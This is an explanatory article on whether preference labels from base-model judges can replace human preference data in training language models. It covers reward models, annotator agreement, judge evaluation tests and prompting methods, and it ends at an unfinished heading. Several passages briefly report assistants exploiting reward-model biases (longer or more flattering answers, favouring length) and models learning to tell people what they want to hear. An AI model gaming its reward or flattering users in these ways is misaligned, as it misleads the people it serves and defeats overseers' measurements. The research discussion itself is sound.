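# Can synthetic expert judgments from base models beat human preference data at scale?

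## What is being compared, and what is the bet?

Developers train language models to behave well partly on judgments about which of two answers is better. Paid people made those judgments for the first assistants. Many now come from other language models. Some researchers think the best judgments could come from a base model, a language model that has had no training as an assistant, even though base models often fail to answer plain questions.

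### Base models and post-training

A base model, or pretrained model, is trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), so it continues whatever text it is given. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert puts the training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, from the web, books, code and documents. In his example, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built from the same base model, names Bush in a full sentence, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

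Post-training is the later training that changes how a base model answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern. Its developers fine-tuned a base model on demonstrations of good answers, collected comparisons between answers, and used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to push the model toward the kind of answer people preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Recipes have since gained more stages, and in maths and code a program can often check the answer and set the reward directly. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that comparisons remain the tool for questions with no checkable answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

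### One preference pair, from prompt to assistant

For example, a prompt might ask for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B mentions light, "the atmosphere and stuff", and physics. An annotator picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the label "A" make up one preference pair.

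The pair then helps to train a reward model, a model that scores responses. Developers usually build one by adding a small final layer to a language model, so that it outputs a single number instead of the next word, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the scores to the label:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

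r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ converts their difference into the probability that A wins. Suppose the reward model initially gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.7. The difference is −0.5, so the formula gives A only a 38% chance of winning. The label is A, so the training loss, −ln(0.38), is high at about 0.97. Training adjusts the scores until A has 1.5 and B has 0.5. Now the difference is 1, the predicted chance is 73%, and the loss has dropped to 0.31. Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only their difference.

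If the annotator had picked B, the same formula would have pushed the scores the other way, because nothing in it depends on facts about the sky. The reward model learns to reward whatever the labels reward, whether that is accuracy, length or a confident tone.

In the last step the assistant-in-training writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is

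average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs themselves. They depend on the labels just as much.

In this process, a small number of labels guides a large amount of training. In one experiment from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs and then trained an assistant against it for 250,000 episodes, about fifty for every label. A mistake repeated across the labels therefore carries over into the grading of all those answers.

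### Where a judgment can come from

"Human preference data" usually means crowd labels, which come from paid annotators without special expertise in the subject. The quality of these labels varies a great deal. In the training set of Alpaca, a public collection of user queries with paired responses, one person judged each pair.

Expert labels come from people with recognised skill in the subject. The market for them has grown. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers to teach and grade models. Experts matter most where nobody can look up the answer. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* considers whether expert ratings in one such case, critiques of arguments, could train a model the way preference data does in RLHF.

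A post-trained chat model can also do the labelling. A developer shows it the prompt and both responses and asks which is better. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), the earliest documented large-scale version, a model chose between responses using a principle drawn from a written list. Training an assistant on these synthetic judgments is called AI feedback.

Labels drawn from a base model are synthetic too, but the generator (the model that produces the judgments) has had no such post-training. It needs some help to act as a judge, through a prompt, a search procedure or a little tuning. That help can include human data, so the line between human and synthetic is not always sharp. *ALMA* (2024), an early attempt from Meta, started from a Llama 3 base model and used 5,000 demonstrations and 4,000 human annotations for the judge, by the paper's count less than 1% of the usual amount.

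Finally, some human preference data comes from recorded decisions that people made for their own reasons. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) turned votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange into 5.8 million training pairs. An answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus one if the questioner had accepted it, so an accepted answer with seven upvotes scored 4. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used up to about 15 million pairs from the same site. They chose it after a trial with 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, in which the StackExchange votes produced the best reward model on every test set.

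Records from science come closer to expert judgment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) paired articles from the same field and year and labelled the one with markedly more citations as better. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) instead used the prestige tier of the journal that published each idea. Such records are plentiful and easy to collect, but they reflect what people were deciding at the time. StackExchange users may vote for an answer because it was quick or funny, and a journal's decision on a paper reflects its methods and results as well as its idea.

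### Why single out the base model

A base model's training text includes textbooks, legal opinions, reviews and forum threads in which specialists correct one another, and a model that predicts such text well has to capture something of how specialists judge. Wen and colleagues argue that pretrained models already represent concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so post-training should only have to draw them out, which researchers call elicitation, rather than teach them. But the same text also includes the judgments of people who aren't experts. A base model can continue a crank's verdict as fluently as a professor's, so something has to steer it toward expert judgment.

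The other half of the argument is that annotators have not shaped the base model. A chat model has been trained on human preferences, so its judgments may inherit the annotators' limits. There is suggestive evidence from Alpaca, where models trained on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, agreed with the test labels 65.2% of the time. The figure was 65.5% for models trained on real human labels and 68.0% for models trained on labels from a Llama base model. Wen and colleagues, who ran the comparison, suggest that human post-training data may have capped GPT-4o's skill as a judge. But GPT-4o judged each example separately, by majority vote over ten samples, while the Llama labels came from a search for a set of labels that fit together, so the search itself could account for the 2.8-point gap between the two. Gong and colleagues, citing earlier work, make the related complaint that preference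 training pushes models toward agreeable, lenient assessments, which makes them worse judges.

Annotators' influence on base models is also a matter of degree. Developers now adjust the data mixture late in pretraining to make base models more flexible, and recent web text includes a lot of chatbot output.

### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the bet is that synthetic judgments overtake human ones and the gap widens with scale. The weak form is that they match human judgments at far lower cost.

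The weak form requires only a tie at a hundredth of the price. The strong form requires a win that grows in a larger experiment, because a lead at one size doesn't show the trend. Wen and colleagues come near the strong form when they describe elicitation as a way to draw out skills "without being bounded by the ability of humans". Their largest experiment, with a Claude 4 Sonnet base model, ended in a tie on average, which fits the weak form.

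The weak form has wide but incomplete support in practice. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* reports that academic work finds synthetic preference data about as good as human data, yet leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The labs may have seen something that public benchmarks miss, but they publish too little about how they collect and use such data for outsiders to tell.

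Neither form removes people entirely. In a blog post on the research in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues say that their method still needs human input, such as a task description or a constitution, because it gives only limited control over the resulting model's behavior. People would still set the standard, and the bet is about who applies it to each pair.

### Three meanings of scale

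"Scale" may refer to the number of labels. A developer can afford a hundred times as many synthetic labels as human ones, and the larger number might make up for somewhat lower quality.

"At scale" may refer to the size of the generator. A larger base model predicts expert text better, so its labels could keep improving with size, while a human annotator's labels stay the same. This reading gives the strong form most of its appeal.

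"Scale" may also refer to how long the assistant trains against the resulting reward model. The reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert describes how training against it for too long commonly raises the score while making the answers worse, often longer or more flattering. The KL penalty slows this drift but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

A gain on one of these scales may not bring a gain on another, or for every kind of judgment. Wang and colleagues varied both the number of forum-vote pairs and the size of the reward model, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The reward models got steadily better at catching planted errors and off-topic answers, but showed no trend on tests of subjective preference. Since the votes were human and the model that grew was the reward model, the experiment doesn't compare synthetic labels with human ones. But it shows why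 a claim that labels improve "with scale" should specify which scale and which kind of judgment.

### Why people hold the bet, and why others doubt it

The most obvious reason to use synthetic judgments is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs at least $1, and sometimes more than $10, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. A million labels would then cost at least $1 million from people and less than $10,000 from a model. The gap is wider for expert labels, since a lawyer paid $400 an hour who spends ten minutes on each comparison costs about $67 per label.

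Speed matters almost as much to the people who run experiments. A typical contract for human data costs around $500,000. The data arrives in batches, and Lambert notes that the buyer throws out much of the early material while both sides settle the instructions. With a model, a developer can rewrite the instructions and relabel everything the same day.

Synthetic judgments may also be more consistent than human ones. Even expert human judges disagree. Gong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which agreement between peer reviewers was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model with a fixed prompt doesn't get tired and can apply much the same standard to the last pair as to the first.

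The most far-reaching reason is that some tasks are too hard for annotators to judge. Someone who cannot follow a long proof or a large program will tend to reward the answer that looks right. Wen and colleagues worry that training on such labels would produce models that tell people what they want to hear, or do things that only seem good. Paying the same annotators more would not fix this. If a base model can judge work that they can't, its advantage should be largest where human labels are least reliable.

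The main doubt about synthetic judgments is systematic error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic data the reverse. Noise tends to cancel out as labels accumulate, but bias does not, so a reward model trained on a million labels with the same bias learns that bias, and the assistant then learns to exploit it. A second model may not catch the problem, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in mistakes among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that similarity rose with capability, though the trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which is a small point in favour of base models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026),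 a study of 15 open-weight models, found a correlation of about 0.25 between models' errors, so one model can still catch some of another's mistakes, but fewer than an independent judge would. Human labels are biased too, and Lambert warns that subtle biases in preference data pass straight into the model. Whether systematic error is a reason to prefer human labels therefore depends on which bias is worse for the task, and on whether anyone can measure it.

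## How could a model's labels be better than people's, and how would anyone know?

Lambert's rule of thumb about noise and bias favours human labels only if a developer can buy enough of them for the noise to cancel. Simple arithmetic shows how many that takes, and how a model's labels could still be better.

### Noise shrinks with more labels, bias does not

Suppose each rater picks the better of two responses 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent, so one rater's slip on a pair makes another's no more likely. A developer asks an odd number of raters, n, and takes the majority. The chance that the majority is right is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of

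C(n, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(n−k)

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k raters are right. With five raters, the chances of exactly three, four and five being right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With seven raters the figure is 87.4%, and with 25 it is about 98%.

Now suppose a model is always wrong on the same 15% of pairs. Its labels are right 85% of the time, and taking the majority of a thousand of them doesn't improve that. The model is more accurate than any single rater or the majority of five, but less accurate than the majority of seven. Seven human labels cost at least $7 by Lambert's estimate, while one label from the model costs less than a cent. On these assumptions, the weak form of the bet looks good, but the strong form fails because a buyer who pays for enough human labels gets a more accurate answer than the model's.

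Most preference datasets don't have seven labels per pair, but training a reward model on many similar pairs also averages out some of the errors. If 70% of the labels favour the better response and the errors are random, Bradley-Terry training still scores that response higher, by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Better labels would widen this gap.

The same reasoning applies to the model's errors. If the 15% of pairs it mislabels had nothing in common, a reward model would average those errors away too. The harmful errors are those with a pattern the reward model can learn, such as choosing the longer response whenever the two are close in quality.

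Models are also noisier than the rule of thumb implies. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the judge's probability of favouring a given item lay between 20% and 80% for 43% of pairs, so a second query could easily reverse the verdict. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human coders using Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Majority voting removed individual quirks in both groups, raising agreement with individual people by 0.07 when the vote was across models and by 0.08 when it was across people.

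### People share mistakes too

The calculation above treats human errors as independent, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose that in 20% of pairs the worse response is confidently wrong, and that raters choose correctly only 40% of the time on those pairs and 77.5% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of seven is right 81.8% of the time instead of 87.4%. However many raters are added, the majority never reaches the model's 85%, and its accuracy eventually settles at 80% because a large enough crowd gets every misleading pair wrong.

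A model can label pairs more accurately than any number of people if its systematic errors affect fewer pairs than theirs do. Whether this happens has to be tested, usually starting with measures of agreement between annotators.

Agreement between people is often low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two public datasets in which several people judged each pair. The weighted κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.268 in MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators clearly diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement looks higher in other collections. *TaP* (2025), for example, reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 preference pairs, and above 90% between models. The higher figure for models could mean less noise or more shared bias, and agreement alone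 can't distinguish the two.

Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of annotator disagreements by cause and found that taste or unclear prompts played a part in more than 75% of them, so low human agreement doesn't mean the labels are full of random mistakes. Verbosity was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while factual or other errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively. When two people want different amounts of detail, collecting more votes shows which preference is more common, and a reward model trained on the majority label learns to favour it. In the study's experiments, reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

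Agreement can also be high when everyone is wrong, because an error that most raters overlook doesn't lower their agreement. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, then had crowdworkers mark the errors in the results. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and found that the crowdworkers had missed factual errors, especially in assertive text. A separate group rated overall quality, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Good answers may sound more assured, so the correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, but that doesn't as easily explain why crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive text. In a related experiment by the same team, crowdworkers agreed fairly well with one another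 about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The evidence on length is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators as a group favoured longer responses, but in their own data, individuals often disagreed about how long an answer should be. Annotators' views matter too, at least on sensitive topics. They often split over whether a model should refuse a request, which Zhang and colleagues connect with earlier findings that judgments of offensive language vary with a person's background and identity. If most annotators have similar backgrounds, their shared views will look like a consensus.

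None of this makes the model's labels better by default. Model judges have their own biases, and a model trained on human text may also have picked up human biases.

### When the test label is wrong

To find out which source of labels is better, a researcher needs golden labels, the ones a study treats as correct. These often come from the same kind of people whose labels are under test, and the effect on the scores is large. If a judge is right with probability a, the golden label is right with probability g, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

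a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − g)

The second term covers pairs on which the judge and the golden label are both wrong, because with only two options they then agree. If the golden label comes from one rater who is right 70% of the time, a perfect judge scores 70%. A judge who is right 85% of the time scores 0.595 + 0.045, or 64%, and a second human rater scores 58%. The judge's 15-point lead over people in accuracy shrinks to 6 points in measured agreement, and a reader who expects good judges to score near 100% would reject all three.

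Independent errors in the golden labels still leave the judges in the right order, but errors the labels share with a judge may not. Suppose the golden label is the majority vote of the large crowd described earlier, which gets 20% of pairs wrong. A perfect judge scores 80%, while a judge who agrees with the crowd on every pair, including its mistakes, scores 100%. This test therefore can't show that any judge is more accurate than the crowd.

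### Four yardsticks

Majority vote is still the most common way to remove noise from golden labels, but it makes comparisons misleading when the human baseline is a single person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with one another 56% of the time, while a model agreed with their majority 72% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the vote, since a typical person would also agree with the majority more often than with another individual. A fairer method sets one person aside and compares both that person and the model with the rest of the group. On that measure, the model did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of comparisons.

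The problem also arises with experts. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared two model judges with the average rating of two experts on emotional support. For one quality, how far a response endorsed the user's view, the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.40, while the models' agreement with the experts' average was at least 0.63. According to the study, this does not show that the models outperformed the experts, because averaging had removed some of each expert's individual variation.

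Using objective correctness avoids the problem when an answer can be checked. If one program runs and the other crashes, the golden label doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Yet Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) observe in *JudgeBench* that tests of model judges have mostly measured alignment with human preferences. Correctness also can't settle which response is clearer or has the better tone.

Reward model benchmarks combine these approaches. RewardBench, the first widely used one, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Some examples pair correct code with buggy code, and others pair a proper refusal with an unsafe answer. For ordinary chat, the labels come from earlier evaluations, and people checked them by hand. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher.

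What developers want in the end is a better assistant, and benchmark accuracy predicts that only loosely. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link in a setting where they controlled the truth. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different fractions of the labels flipped at random. Each model in turn played the part of the true human preferences, and the other nine played imperfect copies. They then optimised an assistant against each copy and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

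(true reward after training on the copy − true reward at the start) / (true reward after training on the truth − true reward at the start)

The experiment used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the assistant itself. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Copies with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different assistants. The experiment used only random flips, so it left out the patterned errors that an assistant can learn to exploit. Accuracy would probably predict the result even less well if those errors were included.

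Results with real reward models are less encouraging. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the resulting assistants. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), one group of eight strong reward models scored from 55.5 to 68.5 on the benchmark, but the assistants trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best assistant came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. The assistants' scores were so close that their order may be due to chance, and the study also found that results depended on whether the reward model and the assistant came from the same model family. A developer can still use a benchmark to rule out poor reward models, but its ranking of good ones is little help in deciding which set of labels to buy.

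*R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, and found that their label accuracy only weakly predicted the quality of the assistant trained with them. A score that also checked the reasoning against a reference correlated far better with that quality, at 0.947 on one benchmark. One explanation is that a judge can choose the right response for a bad reason, such as its length, which training then rewards.

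Judging the trained assistant directly avoids these proxies, but it is expensive, and a bad result could come from either the labels or the training. The original problem also returns, because someone has to judge the assistant's answers.

### How few human labels can a judge save?

A model could do most of that judging, with a few human labels used to correct it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this saves only a small share of the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges.

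In their setup, each of the assistant's answers has a golden score and a judge's score, both either 1 or 0. The aim is to estimate the assistant's average golden score. Both scores are known for a few answers, and only the judge's score is known for any number of others.

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and a judge correctly marks 85% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. On average, the judge will put the assistant's accuracy at 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 78%, which is 12 points too low. Prediction-powered inference estimates this gap from answers that have both a judge's score and a trusted label, then adds it back. The corrected estimate is right on average, but estimating the gap adds noise.

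With a strong assistant, that noise is large compared with what the judge contributes. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge rejects 85 of the 100 bad ones and also 135 of the 900 good ones, so most of its rejections are false alarms. In this example, the full correction is noisier than ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. The estimate is least noisy when the judge's scores get a little over a third of their full weight. Even with unlimited judgments, 1,000 human labels then give an estimate about as precise as 1,350 would without the judge.

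The general limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the golden scores and the judge's scores. No unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ² is about 0.26, which gives the factor of 1.35. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the golden scores at least half the time but no more often than the assistant is right. The factor is then at most two, however many judgments the model supplies.

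The proof assumes that the human labels come from a uniform random sample of the answers, that the method is unbiased, and that it doesn't use the content of the prompts to predict where the judge fails. The main version also requires yes-or-no scores. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference. In practice, the most important condition is that the judge is no more accurate than the assistant. If judging an answer is much easier than producing it, the judge may well be more accurate, and the savings can grow. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the assistant could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four.

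The experiments gave smaller savings than the limit allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons with expert verdicts, the factor was often well below two. With yes-or-no scores, the factor exceeded two only when the flagship models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave probabilities did somewhat better, and with them the factor also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B.

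Skipping the correction is risky because a judge that often agrees with the golden scores can still have a large bias. If it agrees 85% of the time, its estimate of an assistant's quality could be up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it overrates one assistant by 15 points and underrates another by 15, so its ranking is only certain to be right for assistants more than 30 points apart. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise found comparisons between models more fragile than scores for a single model, since a correction that works for one model may not work for the other.

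The theorem is about measurement, so a judge that measures poorly might still supply useful training labels. But the theorem makes the strong form of the bet harder to verify with few golden labels. When a base model labels the training data for an assistant built from it, the judge may well be no more accurate than the finished assistant. A developer who wants an unbiased measure of that assistant would then need at least half as many golden labels as without the judge. The limit also applies to human judges. Dorner and colleagues point out that crowd labels add little to expert labels when the crowd is less accurate than the model being evaluated.

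### The Alternative Annotator Test

A more modest goal is to show that a model could take the place of one more annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical procedure that needs no golden labels:

1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the model's label or that person's label better matches the labels of everyone else. A tie counts as a success for both.
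3. The researcher compares the two success rates. The model wins if its rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
4. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests at once.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For example, suppose a model succeeds on 82% of items and the person set aside succeeds on 88%. If ε is 0.1, the model needs a rate above 78%, so it wins if there are enough items to rule out chance.

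The choice of ε strongly affects whether a model passes. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more and are more reliable. A model therefore gets the most leeway when it is compared with experts.

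They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, the dataset most like preference labelling, where the expert annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time, but it did not beat any of the three experts when its prompt had no worked examples. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the experts, because it is hard for any model to win by a significant margin when annotators disagree a lot.

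*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) revised the procedure for datasets in which different people label different items, as is usual with preference data. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, swaps one for the model's, and measures the change in agreement. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement rose, so the model was a better addition than another person from the same pool.

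The results depended heavily on the task. On MultiPref, swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33. On a dataset about persuasiveness, human agreement was 0.31, and swapping in any of the models lowered it to 0.18 or less.

A model that passes either test preserves what the annotators have in common, including their shared mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test for categorical labels always predicts the majority vote. The test therefore fits the weak form of the bet well but the strong form poorly, because an expert who correctly disagreed with the majority would score lower. Omar and colleagues could check their test against known answers on one image dataset. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people were right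 94% of the time on those images, which left little room for shared mistakes.

Omar and colleagues' test is much harder to apply to preference data. They recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, which include images, video and speech.

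## How is a base model made to produce expert judgments?

A base model that is given two responses and asked which is better may continue with a third response or a forum user's complaint about the question. A developer has to either arrange the text so that a verdict is the likely continuation or build the pair so that the better response is clear in advance.

### Reading a preference from two tokens

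In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers took labels for harmlessness from a "feedback model", which the paper describes as typically a pretrained model. Labels for helpfulness still came from people. The procedure for one pair was:

1. The assistant-in-training writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A template presents the conversation, a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and the responses as options (A) and (B). It ends with "The answer is:".
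3. The feedback model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the developer reads off the log probabilities of the two options.
4. The developer rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one.

One of the principles asked for the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

Suppose the log probabilities are −1.2 for A and −2.3 for B. The probabilities are then about 0.30 and 0.10, and the other 60% is spread over continuations that aren't answers at all. Rescaling gives

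0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75

This is a soft label: A wins with weight 0.75 and B with weight 0.25. The reward model's training loss becomes

−0.75 × ln P(A beats B) − 0.25 × ln P(B beats A)

which is lowest when the reward model gives A a 75% chance, so that A's score is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, above B's. That is also the gap between the two log probabilities, so the reward model copies how strongly the feedback model leans as well as which way. With a hard label of "A", the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones in *Constitutional AI*. The researchers suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options given 75% were right about three quarters of the time.

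Rescaling can hide a model's failure to give a verdict. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 also produce a label of 0.75, although the model is almost certain that the text continues with something else. The order of the options also affects the label. If a response gets 75% when listed first and 45% when listed second, a single query mostly measures its position. Averaging the two orders gives 60%. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found that this averaging raised the mean accuracy of 50 open-weight judges from 57.7% to 62.5% across eight benchmarks.

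They also found that the verdict can leave out information present in the model. On a test set where the answer that looks better is actually worse, the averaged verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe, a small classifier trained on the same judges' internal activations, matched them 84.6% of the time. Length explains a lot of that, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. But the probe still scored 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. This supports the idea that elicitation is the bottleneck, at least on pairs like these. However, the probe was trained on human labels, and it did no better than the averaged verdicts on a set of ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

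The judge can also write out its reasoning before it answers. For this, *Constitutional AI* replaced the pretrained model with one already trained by RLHF, because the RLHF model wrote better reasoning. The reasoning usually stated which response was better, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped them to between 40% and 60%. Clamping turned a 99% verdict into 60% and limited the score gap the reward model could learn from one label to about 0.41.

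A written principle is also limited to what its author could put into words, and no read-out can fix that. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this leaves out. They trained two models to predict recorded human choices, such as paper acceptances and magazine picks, one from the texts and the other from scores for written criteria and automatic checks. The criteria accounted for at least 85% of the shared preference in journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. A base model might supply some of the rest from its pretraining text, but the study doesn't show that it can, because the model that captured the rest had learned it from human choices.

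### Few-shot prompting

*Constitutional AI* also used few-shot prompting, which means putting several worked examples in the prompt before the new pair. Each example contains a principle, two responses and an answer. The developer then reads the same two probabilities.

Base models need these examples more than chat models do, because the examples show that the document is a series of comparisons with one-letter answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of whether judges favour their own responses, gave examples to its pretrained judges but not to its post-trained ones. Adding examples for three post-trained judges changed the win rates by at most four percentage points.

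Examples also add information. If a specialist chose the answers, the new label depends partly on that specialist's judgment. If six of the eight answers are "A", the model may learn that A is common. Examples with random answers still show the format, so comparing them with correctly answered examples can show how much the answers contribute. Internal Coherence Maximization, the search that produced the Llama labels for Alpaca, avoids human answers by filling the prompt with examples that the base model labelled itself.

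### Continuing the text of an expert

The most direct way to draw on specialist writing in the pretraining text is to make the prompt look like something a specialist wrote. To compare two explanations of a heart drug, the prompt might open as a cardiologist's review for a medical journal, set out both explanations, and stop at "The more accurate explanation is". The developer can then compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two options, or sample several complete reviews and count how many favor each one.

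The result is a prediction of what cardiologists would say. If 70% of them would choose the first explanation, a perfect predictor gives that option a probability of 70%, which may be far from the probability that the explanation is correct. Taking the more probable option therefore amounts to taking a majority vote of cardiologists. This vote is more accurate than a single cardiologist when most cardiologists are right, for the same reason that seven raters are more accurate than one. But if 70% of them hold an outdated view, a better predictor will choose the wrong answer more reliably. The best judgment would sometimes disagree with the majority, but next-token training rewards a model for matching the author, whether or not the author is right.

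A prompt that overstates the author's credentials could also steer the model toward imitating unreliable writers in its training text, since many people on the web who call themselves leading authorities are trying to sell a product or service.

No base model has to act out one cardiologist at a time, because a developer can also ask for the panel's split directly. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared the two approaches on 59 survey questions about the economy. In emulation, a model answers as one member of the public at a time and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model states the share of people who would choose each option. The error is the share of answers that would have to move for the model's distribution to match the real one:

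| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were much better at emulation. Post-trained models gave answers that were too alike and roughly doubled the real differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while base models shrank those differences to about 70% of their true size. But the error of the base models' emulation was barely below 0.271, the error from assuming that every option is equally popular. For the two larger models, asking the post-trained version directly was the most accurate method. A developer who wants a panel's verdict but not its individual reviews may do better with a chat model. The survey covered public opinion, not expertise,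 and the largest developers don't release their base models, so the pattern could differ at the frontier.

Two other studies find that post-training changes how models simulate people. In *SimBench* (2025), base models were more accurate on questions that divided people, while instruction-tuned models were more accurate where people agreed. This is a mixed result for using base models to label data, because a preference label is most useful when specialists largely agree on it. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) found that three frontier models misjudged the size of effects in social science experiments by more than an unadapted Qwen3.6 model did. The paper attributes this to post-training making the simulated participants too uniform, but the models also differ in other ways.

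### Do expert personas help?

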